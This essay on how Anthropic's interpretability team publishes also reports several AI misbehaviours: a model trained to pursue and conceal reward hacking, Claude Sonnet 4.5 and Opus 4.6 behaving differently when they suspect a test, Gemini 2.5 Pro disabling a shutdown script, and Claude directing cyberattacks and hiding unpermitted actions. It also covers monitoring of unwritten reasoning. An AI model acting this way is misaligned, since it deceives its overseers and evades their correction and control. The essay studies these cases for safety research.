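where a is the activity of the first feature and w is the strength of its connection to the second on this prompt. In the complete graph, the edges into a feature add up to its activity once the total passes a threshold, so they show how much each earlier feature contributed. Some nodes in the graph have no edges leading into them and no meaning that a person can read. These are error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to capture.

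The reader can also select and group nodes, as the researchers did to make their diagram, so anyone who doubts one of the groups can try another.

The company's summary for general readers mentioned two paths. The diagram in *Circuit Tracing* has three, because some features estimate the sum with medium precision. The graph also contains many features that represent little more than the fact that the prompt is about numbers. The answer depends on them, but they don't explain why it is 95, so the researchers usually left them out of their diagrams.

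Even the graph is incomplete. The raw version for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so by default the software removes about nine in ten nodes and keeps about one edge in 500, while preserving roughly 80% of the influence on the answer. For the Biology report, the researchers also marked certain nodes as important so that the software would keep them. The graphs readers can explore therefore depend partly on what the researchers already believed mattered.

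The researchers found the features hard to label. Judging from passages alone, they thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed. The addition grids showed them such mistakes. Most features have no such grid, since nobody can list, for example, every request a model might refuse, so their labels are probably less accurate.

### What a PDF would lose and what readers still can't do

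A PDF could include the simplified diagram, the grids and the experimental results, which make up most of the argument. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tell readers that they don't need the interactive graphs to follow the report, and warn that the interface is complex and takes time to learn.

A PDF would lose much of the evidence for the labels and groups. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure whether their groups of features make sense. They left readers to check this, which requires opening the features, and the reports provide thousands of pages of example passages for this purpose. In a conventional paper, they would probably have had to report a measurement instead. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether many outsiders have checked a label or none have.

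Readers can't replace 36 with 47 in the prompt and see whether the same features appear, because that would require access to Haiku's internal activity. They also can't repeat the experiments in which the researchers altered the model, or try them on other sums. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, but it gave 91. The researchers warned against reading too much into the exact numbers.

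Choices within an experiment raise a similar problem. A feature in these graphs can affect many of the model's layers, so the researchers had to choose the layers in which to change it. In *Circuit Tracing* they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. In the Biology report they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which reduces the risk of fitting the explanation to the result. But readers can't rerun the experiments with other settings.

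Readers also have to rely on the researchers to know how common a mechanism is. In the best-known case, Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active at the line break, before the model writes the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" makes it write a line that ends in "habit". The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. They also added a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This wider test is much better evidence than one couplet, and readers get it from the text rather than the graph.

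The authors estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Near the beginning of the Biology report, they say that its ten cases come from these successes.

*Circuit Tracing* also includes graphs of cases where the method fails. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to output "Sally" again, but not why the model attended to that word. The team had explained this behavior in 2021 with induction heads, so it concedes that the new method is a step backward in this case. In another example, Haiku correctly chooses 1945 from three options as the year World War II ended, but the graph doesn't show how it arrived at that answer. These examples show other researchers which questions the method can't answer.

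### Who did the work and how long it took

The contributions statements divide the work into methodology, infrastructure and tools, the interactive graph interface, case studies, writing and review, and support and leadership. The interface has its own heading, separate from the other software. The Biology report calls the interface one of the work's most important advances over earlier research and says that the raw graphs are not particularly useful without it.

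The list of contributions puts writing, review and the software behind the articles under one heading, and it has no heading for editing. The contribution statement in the Biology report covers the case studies of both reports, which suggests that the team organized them as one project. The eight main contributors include Adam Pearce, who had built feature displays for the Sonnet report, and Joshua Batson, the contact author for both March 2025 reports.

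The authors thank 35 people who read a draft of the Biology report, and the teams that trained Haiku and ran the computing cluster. They also thank the communications team, especially Stuart Ritchie, for helping to explain the research to the public.

The authors estimate how much computing the work required, but not how much staff time went into the reports. When the method works, they say, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours. Testing that picture takes longer. Since only about one prompt in four gave a satisfying result, the researchers also spent time on many graphs that readers never see. They labeled features largely by hand. They sometimes started from labels written by an AI model but found human ones more reliable, and no automatic way of grouping features worked well enough.

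*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate the labeling of features in these graphs, which it describes as labor-intensive for people. If AI models can do this well, the most tedious part of producing such a report will take much less work, though somebody will still have to decide which graphs are worth showing.

Publishing the interface probably took less work than building one only for readers would have. The team already used it for research, so it would have had to do much of that work even if it had published the results as a PDF. The interactive form is therefore easier for a group that already studies its data this way than for one that would have to make the figures specially.

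### Summaries, interviews and tools for open models

Few people will read 40,000 words about a language model, so most encountered the research in a shorter form. Anthropic published its summary for general readers, Batson and Ameisen explained the work on podcasts, and Batson also lectured on it at Stanford. A podcast host can ask the questions a reader might have, but the answers are simpler than the reports and leave out most of the qualifications.

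Readers can also use the method themselves. The team released the code for the graph interface alongside *Circuit Tracing*. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program, then developed the software library *circuit-tracer* with Lindsey and Ameisen. It draws attribution graphs for open models and displays them in the same interface as the reports. Users can enter their own prompts, and they can set a feature to any value and watch how the model's answer changes, neither of which readers of the reports can do with Haiku.

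In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They also connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, so people can use it without writing code. They presented the library at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, in November 2025.

The library works only for models that already have transcoders, the trained substitutes from which the graphs are made. Training these can be expensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, in hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI:

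| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

A university group could probably afford the first, but the second costs about 18 times as much. Sharing finished transcoders therefore matters as much as sharing code. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, August 2025) announced open transcoders on Neuronpedia, a video tutorial and a new version of the library. *CLT-Forge* (2026) later added a library for training the kind of transcoders the team had used.

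Outside researchers at Goodfire also tested the method on a mechanism they already understood. Their *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* largely follows the procedure in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then published replications and extensions jointly with researchers from Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, the organization behind Neuronpedia. Their article has 18 authors and includes a guide called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies".

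### Readers, citations and preservation

Some readers like the format. The programmer Simon Willison, who recommended both reports on a widely read blog, was delighted that they were web pages and not PDFs. He is only one reader, and programmers are more likely than most people to enjoy exploring a complicated graph in a browser.

Newcomers seem to need help reading the reports. The essay *Tracing Thought in Language Models* is partly a primer on the concepts behind the Biology report, and the guide "for Dummies" does something similar for the graphs. In the figures, a reader has to move a mouse over a box to see its features and hold down a key while clicking to group them, which is awkward on a phone and may be impossible with a screen reader.

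The length matters less if readers can choose what to read. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers who want the broader findings to skip the detailed evaluation, and the ten cases in the Biology report are largely self-contained. But a skeptical reader has to read most of both reports to learn how far each claim holds, because some of the limits are explained in notes and appendices.

Researchers have had no trouble citing the reports. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), for example, uses the team's suggested citation, with the web address. People seem to copy the citation exactly. The one for *Circuit Tracing* gives an author's surname as "Ben Thompson" instead of "Thompson", and Goodfire's reference list repeats this. Citing a particular passage is harder, because a web page has no page numbers and the authors refer to sections by name. One person put a copy of *Circuit Tracing*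 on a personal website and added section numbers.

The main risk is that parts of the reports will stop working. Citations that rely on the web address will work only while Anthropic keeps the site online. The interactive graphs also need their data files and software that still runs in future browsers. The software is fairly safe, because the team released it and other people now use it. The data is more vulnerable, because if the graphs of Haiku disappeared, only Anthropic could remake them, and only if it had kept the model and its transcoders. A PDF would preserve the text and the simplified diagrams, but not the evidence that readers need to check the labels. Anthropic could preserve that evidence by depositing a dated copy of the pages, code and graph data in a public archive that assigns permanent identifiers.

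## From long-term reverse engineering to safety investigations, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, a month after the reports on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a medical scan. Researchers would examine a new model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, correct what they found through further training, and scan the model again. He thought such checks would probably become a key part of how developers test their most capable models.

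Amodei also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability could diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, but he feared that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal seems to reflect when he thought people would need the scan as much as how fast the research was going. He didn't define "most" or "reliably", so it will be hard to tell whether the company has met the goal.

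He conceded that even a complete list of a model's concepts and circuits would not by itself reduce any of the risks he described. Over the next 20 months, the team spent more and more of its time on the gap between understanding a model and reducing those risks.

### The auditing game

Anthropic had published one attempt to close it, two weeks before the Haiku reports. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a joint project of the interpretability and Alignment Science teams. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Four other teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the first group had trained it.

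The hidden objective relied on a common way of training chatbots. A second AI, called a reward model, imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score well. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents about these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku exploited the other five as well. The 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that Haiku had learned that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that it was seeking high scores in general. They also trained it never to admit that it had this goal.

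Three of the four investigating teams could search a sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the odd behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause. Only the three teams with access to the data succeeded.

When the investigators asked Haiku to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also began an answer for it in the style of secret notes, which Haiku sometimes continued by revealing that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. But the decisive step was finding the few training documents about the 52 mistakes. One researcher on the best-performing team did this in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave Haiku a prompt about an AI model with worrying behaviors and looked through the active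 features until one turned out to represent reward model mistakes.

The researchers were astonished at first, because they seemed to have extracted something the model knew and was hiding. They then tried the simpler method of searching the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same prompt, which found the documents equally well. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when an investigator started from a single odd behavior. For example, if Haiku adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, searching the data for similar text finds only more recipes. But the features active while Haiku writes the recipe include some for reward model mistakes. By switching these features on and off, the researchers confirmed that they caused Haiku to add the chocolate.

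Amodei accurately cited the exercise as one in which several teams succeeded and some used interpretability productively. The researchers were more cautious, writing that their work didn't yet show whether interpretability helps in real audits. They had run the game only once, with four teams, and a real model's fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it. When they compared the successful teams with the unsuccessful one, they emphasized access to the data rather than interpretability.

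Anthropic could also reuse the exercise as a test. According to the index of its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported in July 2025 that AI agents could uncover hidden goals in such tests, released an open replication of the game's model that December, and released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, in March 2026. The open replication lets outsiders practice on a model whose internals they can examine.

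### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Later in 2025, interpretability researchers investigated Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic was about to release. The company tests new models by putting them in invented situations where they could do something harmful. According to Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behavior in these tests unexpectedly fell to 0% for Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one.

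Jack Lindsey's group used steering, much like the simple method that Lindsey had tried on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers took a pattern of activity v that represents the idea of being tested, and subtracted it from the model's internal activity h during the tests:

h → h − αv

The constant α sets how strongly the researchers suppress the idea. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Anthropic published the study in the model's system card, the document a developer releases with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and risks.

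The 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with customers, because the tests are designed to tempt the model. Steering removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. Steering can also disturb a model in other ways. But the study showed that a score of 0% did not prove good behavior, and its results were ready in time for the audit before release.

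Smith and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, even though researchers had hoped they would find cleaner patterns for this kind of use. The team's years of work on autoencoders had trained people to look inside a large model and produced the software to do it. For this problem, that experience seems to have mattered more than the autoencoders.

### Three reports from 2026

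The team's page features three of Anthropic's 2026 reports, which are about emotions, plain-language descriptions of a model's activity, and the thoughts a model can put into words.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked why language models sometimes seem to have emotions and whether this affects their behavior. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the model's activity over each set, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The resulting patterns track meaning and not just emotional words, since their strength changed when the researchers varied only the dose of Tylenol in a user's message. The patterns also influence behavior. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model considered an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212 points on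 a scale like the one used to rank chess players, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Other patterns changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or cheated on tasks. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked whether a model could describe its own internal activity in ordinary sentences. They trained two copies of it together. The first turns a list of numbers h, the activity at one point, into a text, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the first copy for texts that allow a good reconstruction ĥ, which the researchers score as

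1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activity. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in this score requires the texts to be true or even readable, but they became more informative as training went on.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether a language model has anything like the small part of human brain activity that people can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a reader who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the processes that control posture and breathing. To find such activity in Claude, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts the model is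 ready to put into words by averaging how small changes at one point in the model affect its later computation. They found a limited set of these concepts in the model's middle layers. The model can report them, hold them in mind when asked, and use them in reasoning steps it doesn't write out, but much of its routine processing doesn't use them.

These reports describe a model's thinking at a higher level than an attribution graph does. An emotion pattern or a written description summarizes the model's state at some moment without showing which computations led to it. Psychology is a fair comparison for much of this work, whereas the team's main report of 2025 had "biology" in its title. The notes for the podcast episode *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026) call Lindsey the leader of Anthropic's "psych team".

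Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model, the same couplet for which an attribution graph had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku planning the word "rabbit". The description of Opus 4.6's activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into numbers, and steered the model with the difference. The model rhymed with the new words about half the time, sometimes awkwardly. The description takes a minute to read, while a researcher needed an hour or two for a graph. But unlike the graph, the description doesn't show which features led to the planned word.

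Natural language autoencoders were also the most directly useful of the three for safety work. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. During the audit before the model's release, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The descriptions also revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers also had AI agents use the method to investigate the model from the 2025 auditing game. The agents could find the cause of its behavior without the training data that had been crucial for the human teams.

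The descriptions can be false, however. For example, the system may report that a text about a dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighboring words. They checked their main cases with other methods, including steering, attribution graphs and inspection of the training data. They couldn't check directly whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, and could show only that the descriptions suggested this more often for tests than for real conversations, and less often after they made a test more realistic.

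### The statement of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced the team's new priorities on the Thread. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year it had shifted toward research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction. The reports from April to July already showed this change.

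Lindsey's general reason is that safety work now needs interpretability to explain misaligned behavior, catch it as it happens, and predict how training will affect a model's later conduct. Monitoring is a particular concern because developers currently watch their models mostly by reading what they write, including their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's thinking never appears in writing, monitors will have to read its internal activity instead. These results from two companies make the worry credible, but they don't show that interpretability can do this monitoring. A monitor that sometimes invents details, as the natural language autoencoders do, would raise false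 alarms and miss some real problems.

Lindsey is also concerned with incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone then has to establish why the model acted as it did and explain this to the public. That often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time, which outward behavior alone may not reveal. The team put significant effort into several such investigations in 2026.

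The team now works mainly on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviors to their causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and on generalization, meaning how training in some situations affects behavior in others. It still studies small parts of models too. In May 2026 Anthropic released HeadVis, an interactive tool for examining attention heads, and team members returned to studying individual neurons that year.

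The period 6 to 18 months after the statement runs from June 2027 to June 2028 and includes Amodei's deadline. But the current work differs somewhat from what he promised. He described a scan that would find most problems before anyone had noticed them, while an investigation starts from a problem somebody has already seen. The investigators may explain every incident correctly and still not know what a scan of the same model would have missed. The monitoring work is closer to his goal because a monitor has to find problems nobody has pointed out.

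### Google DeepMind's change and the case for long-term work

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, on December 1, 2025. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter directly for the safe arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work). In an interview recorded in July 2025, their leader, Neel Nanda, had already told Robert Wiblin that he no longer hoped the field would fully reverse engineer AI models. In a talk the day after the announcement, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used Anthropic's study of Sonnet 4.5 as a leading example of the new approach.

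The DeepMind team based its decision partly on its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 studying. It had improved the usual measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity, but couldn't say what a better score allowed anyone to do. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority, concluding that they are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what to study do better to collect data about it.

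They now recommend trying simple methods first and measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Before using any interpretability tools, the researchers read its written reasoning and saw that the model was confused by instructions both to finish some math problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

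The two teams differ on how much to structure the research. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind advise researchers to limit open exploration to a fixed period, and aim to learn within two weeks whether an idea is working. Lindsey told them that objective tasks are useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful before then. His group picks an interesting behavior and tries everything until it understands it. Smith and colleagues consider the group unusually successful at this, but doubt that many others could work the same way.

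Smith and colleagues' post prompted a long discussion about whether the field was giving up something it would need. The researcher Richard Ngo argued in the comments that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, certainly not before they had developed them. One commenter replied that most progress comes from modest steps. Another pointed out that this kind of curiosity had also driven the development of AI, including its dangers. A third, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the disappointment was entirely foreseeable.

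The post grants part of Ngo's argument. It acknowledges that the DeepMind team disagrees internally about how much basic science to do, and it supports some of the field continuing with it. But it argues that too many researchers choose basic science because they enjoy it. This claim is about the balance across the field in late 2025, and it has become weaker now that two of the best-known teams have moved in the same direction.

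The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability takes a lot of resources, so when researchers have to compete on practical tests with less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, they abandon the work that produced understanding in favor of whatever scores well. Its main example is the natural language autoencoder. Nobody can trace which part of the model's activity led to a given description, and the system may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. The essay calls on researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving test scores.

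This seems too strict, because the descriptions helped find an error in training data, which the researchers confirmed by looking at the data. But they could trust the descriptions only because they had other ways to check them. Some of these checks, such as attribution graphs, came out of the long-term program, as did the autoencoder that the fastest team used in the auditing game. A team that works only on problems due within 18 months will keep using such tools without replacing them, and newer models may need new ones.

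The main argument for the shift is that if AI systems may become dangerous within a few years, a method that is ready in ten will come too late. The incidents Lindsey mentions have already happened. Another argument is that the team seems to have learned things from practical work that it had not learned from years of improving autoencoders. An organization of Anthropic's size should probably do both practical work and basic research. The team says it still does basic research, but it hasn't published how many people work on each.

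### Where the results appear now

Before 2025, nearly everything the team had to report was on the Thread. Its safety work now appears in several places with different deadlines.

| Where | Example | When it has to be ready | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Emotion concepts | When the authors decide | Interpretability researchers |
| System card | Evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 | When the model is released | Customers, officials, safety researchers |
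| Company post | Incident investigations | While people are still asking about the incident | The public and the press |
| Alignment Science Blog | Activation Oracles | When the authors decide | Alignment researchers |

The blog's editors say that the Thread's informal Circuits Updates inspired it, and they use it for notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication. The two sites now share material. *Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, is about training language models to answer questions about their own internal activity. The team linked to it from the Thread as a "cross-post". Natural language autoencoders, which are based on the same idea but don't need examples of correct answers, appeared on the Thread five months later.

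A system card has a much firmer deadline than a paper. Researchers who find something odd two days before a release can report it briefly, delay the release or leave it out. The team that developed natural language autoencoders used both formats. They investigated the language switching during the audit of Opus 4.6, when the company needed an answer, and later published the investigation as a case study with an interactive display of the descriptions.

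The Thread's slower schedule leaves time for outsiders to influence the work. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who study the theory of consciousness behind the workspace report, exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in late May and early June 2026. The report was still changing then, partly in response to the exchange, and came out on July 6. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), italicizes the passages on findings made after its first draft, so readers can see where the exchange made a difference. Such a discussion would be hard to fit into the last weeks before a model's release.

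Company posts reach the most people, and the team now writes them routinely. For the reports on emotions and the workspace, Anthropic published a plain summary on the same day as the full version. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* likewise explains the method without equations. For the incident investigations, however, the company's post is the main publication. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists these investigations under the alignment team, although Lindsey describes them as a significant investment by the interpretability team. The listing doesn't show what the interpretability researchers contributed.

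Some results also appear on arXiv or LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, cites the emotion report both as a web page and as an arXiv preprint. The October 2026 Circuits Update covers an improved Jacobian lens, and the full account is on LessWrong. The description of the R-lens, an earlier refinement that the improved lens builds on, is also there.

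The Thread's index is therefore no longer a good guide to the team's work. Anyone who read only the Thread in 2025 would have missed the study of Sonnet 4.5, which DeepMind's researchers used to open their case for changing direction. Even Lindsey's statement relies on evidence published elsewhere. One of the main reasons for the new priorities, the finding that Mythos 5.2 can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, is in a subsection four levels down in a system card.

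## Publishing without peer review: the criticisms, the substitutes and a test

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, complained in May 2024 that Anthropic doesn't take part in peer review, which would normally limit overstated claims. This is mostly true of the long reports on the Thread, though several are also on arXiv, and team members have co-written papers for reviewed venues.

| Work | Where it appeared | When |
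|---|---|---|
| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | arXiv | September 2022, six months after the web version |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | arXiv | September 2022, the same month as the web version |
| *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* | arXiv | March 2025 |
| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a reviewed journal | September 2025 |
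| *Circuit-Tracer* | BlackboxNLP, a reviewed workshop | November 2025 |
| *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* | arXiv | 2026 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | arXiv | May 2026, two years after the web version |

Other reports may have arXiv versions too. Neither of the two reviewed papers is a team report about Claude. Sharkey and colleagues surveyed the whole field. Batson is a co-author, but most of the others work outside Anthropic, and at least one contributor did the work before joining the company. *Circuit-Tracer* is about software for open models.

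The survey weakens one defense of the team's practice. Conference page limits don't suit long reports, but *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* takes long papers all year round, and its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims rather than how important the results are. Review delayed the survey's publication until about eight months after its preprint, but anyone could read the preprint in the meantime. The team could also submit a report while keeping the interactive version on the Thread.

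Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained why it put the Sonnet report on arXiv two years after publishing it. The arXiv version is still dated May 21, 2024.

### Chosen examples and missing baselines

On May 5, 2024, sixteen days before the Sonnet report came out, Casper published ten predictions about what the team's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve, each with a probability p. Casper then gave the report 1 − p points for each prediction it fulfilled and −p for each one it didn't. The report fulfilled three and scored −0.74, which means the ten probabilities added up to 3.74 and Casper had expected nearly four successes.

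That is a small shortfall, and Casper praised the experiments. The complaint was mainly that the team had shown striking examples of its own choosing but hadn't beaten other methods at a task set in advance, such as finding and removing a harmful behavior. Commenters replied that it was worth knowing whether the method worked on a large model at all, and that outsiders couldn't run that experiment.

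The report contains more systematic evidence than this criticism suggests. Templeton and colleagues said that the four features they examined first were easy to interpret and not representative. They had Claude 3 Opus rate the passages that activate each of the four from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). They later analyzed a random sample of features. But when they compared steering with the autoencoder's features to steering with a simpler method, they used only cases in which the autoencoder's feature had already worked, which favored the autoencoder.

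Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warning that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track human emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for testing so many places in the brain at once. Even a random network passes on some of the patterns in the text it is given, so an autoencoder may find a feature for Hebrew that reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. Olah and Jermyn's advice to trust patterns too complex to be noise doesn't help much here, because the pattern is real but comes from the text.

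Steering is better evidence, because turning up a feature in a random network wouldn't make it write about the Golden Gate Bridge. But Méloux and colleagues say that causal methods can mislead too. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative and state how uncertain it is.

Casper was right to ask about baselines. On AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, sparse autoencoders do worse than simple methods. By December 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had given autoencoders a lower priority, partly for similar reasons. Conference reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with simpler methods, so peer review would most likely have helped with this objection more than with the others.

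### Earlier work and a divided field

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described a related problem in their 2024 paper "Mechanistic?". Researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, had examined how language models work internally for years before "mechanistic interpretability" became a popular name and a separate community formed around it. Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using "mechanistic" for claims about cause and effect, for any study of a model's internals, for the newer community, and for interpretability research in general. Groups that use different words and publish in different places easily miss each other's results.

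Casper objected, for example, that the Sonnet report did not cite the line of research that includes a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model. Researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one of BERT's neurons and found a convincing pattern. When they searched a different collection of text, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences, as *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) recounts. The result bears directly on the team's work, because the team labels features from the passages that activate them most.

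The team does read other people's work. The Sonnet report cites at least 75 sources, and many of the Circuits Updates review outside papers. But the team can't cite papers it doesn't know about. If the conference had assigned an anonymous reviewer from the other community, that reviewer might have pointed out the BERT paper.

### Results on closed models

Outsiders can't check what the team has found inside Claude. Peer review wouldn't change that, because reviewers seldom repeat experiments even when they have the means. Outsiders can try the same method on another model, though, and this has become much easier. In *J-space, open models*, Elie took up questions that the team's 2026 workspace report had left open, such as when the structure forms during training and whether it carries over from one model to another. Elie isn't an expert in the field and calls nearly everything on the page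 "vibe coded". Anthropic's model Fable suggested experiments, ran them almost on its own, and wrote the article. Elie wouldn't have had time to do this by hand. There are now many more attempts to extend the team's work than there would otherwise be, but somebody has to check them, and pages like Elie's give no sign that an expert has.

The objection has become more serious since the team turned to safety investigations. An explanation of why Claude attacked a particular computer system applies only to Claude, so an outside group would need access to the model's internal activity to check it. No journal asks for that much access for its reviewers.

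### Publicity

Casper also suspected that the research served to make Anthropic look good. The Sonnet report came out with a New York Times article and a series of posts by the company and its staff. Casper worried about the effect on policy, because the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told a government that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being "black boxes".

A commenter answered that the firm itself had made this false claim, and that Olah had told the New York Times that many challenges remained. Casper called the point basically fair but thought that confident statements contributed to the misunderstanding, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", the first of the Sonnet report's key results. In the abstract of the arXiv version, Templeton and colleagues also admit that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether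 the features faithfully capture what the model computes. Both statements can be true, since a feature can be easy to interpret and still be a poor account of the computation, but few newspaper readers will see the second one. Reviewers might have asked for the two statements to appear side by side, but they would have had no say over the press coverage.

### Doubts about the whole approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the team is attempting something impossible. They compare AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following single molecules. A large model's parameters take up terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could explain the model, they argue, its developers could have built a far smaller one. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

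Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with a list of methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but researchers found that the maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random values. In a DeepMind study of the language model Chinchilla, researchers needed months to find the neurons involved in one task, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They have used it in their own research, so they have a stake in the argument.

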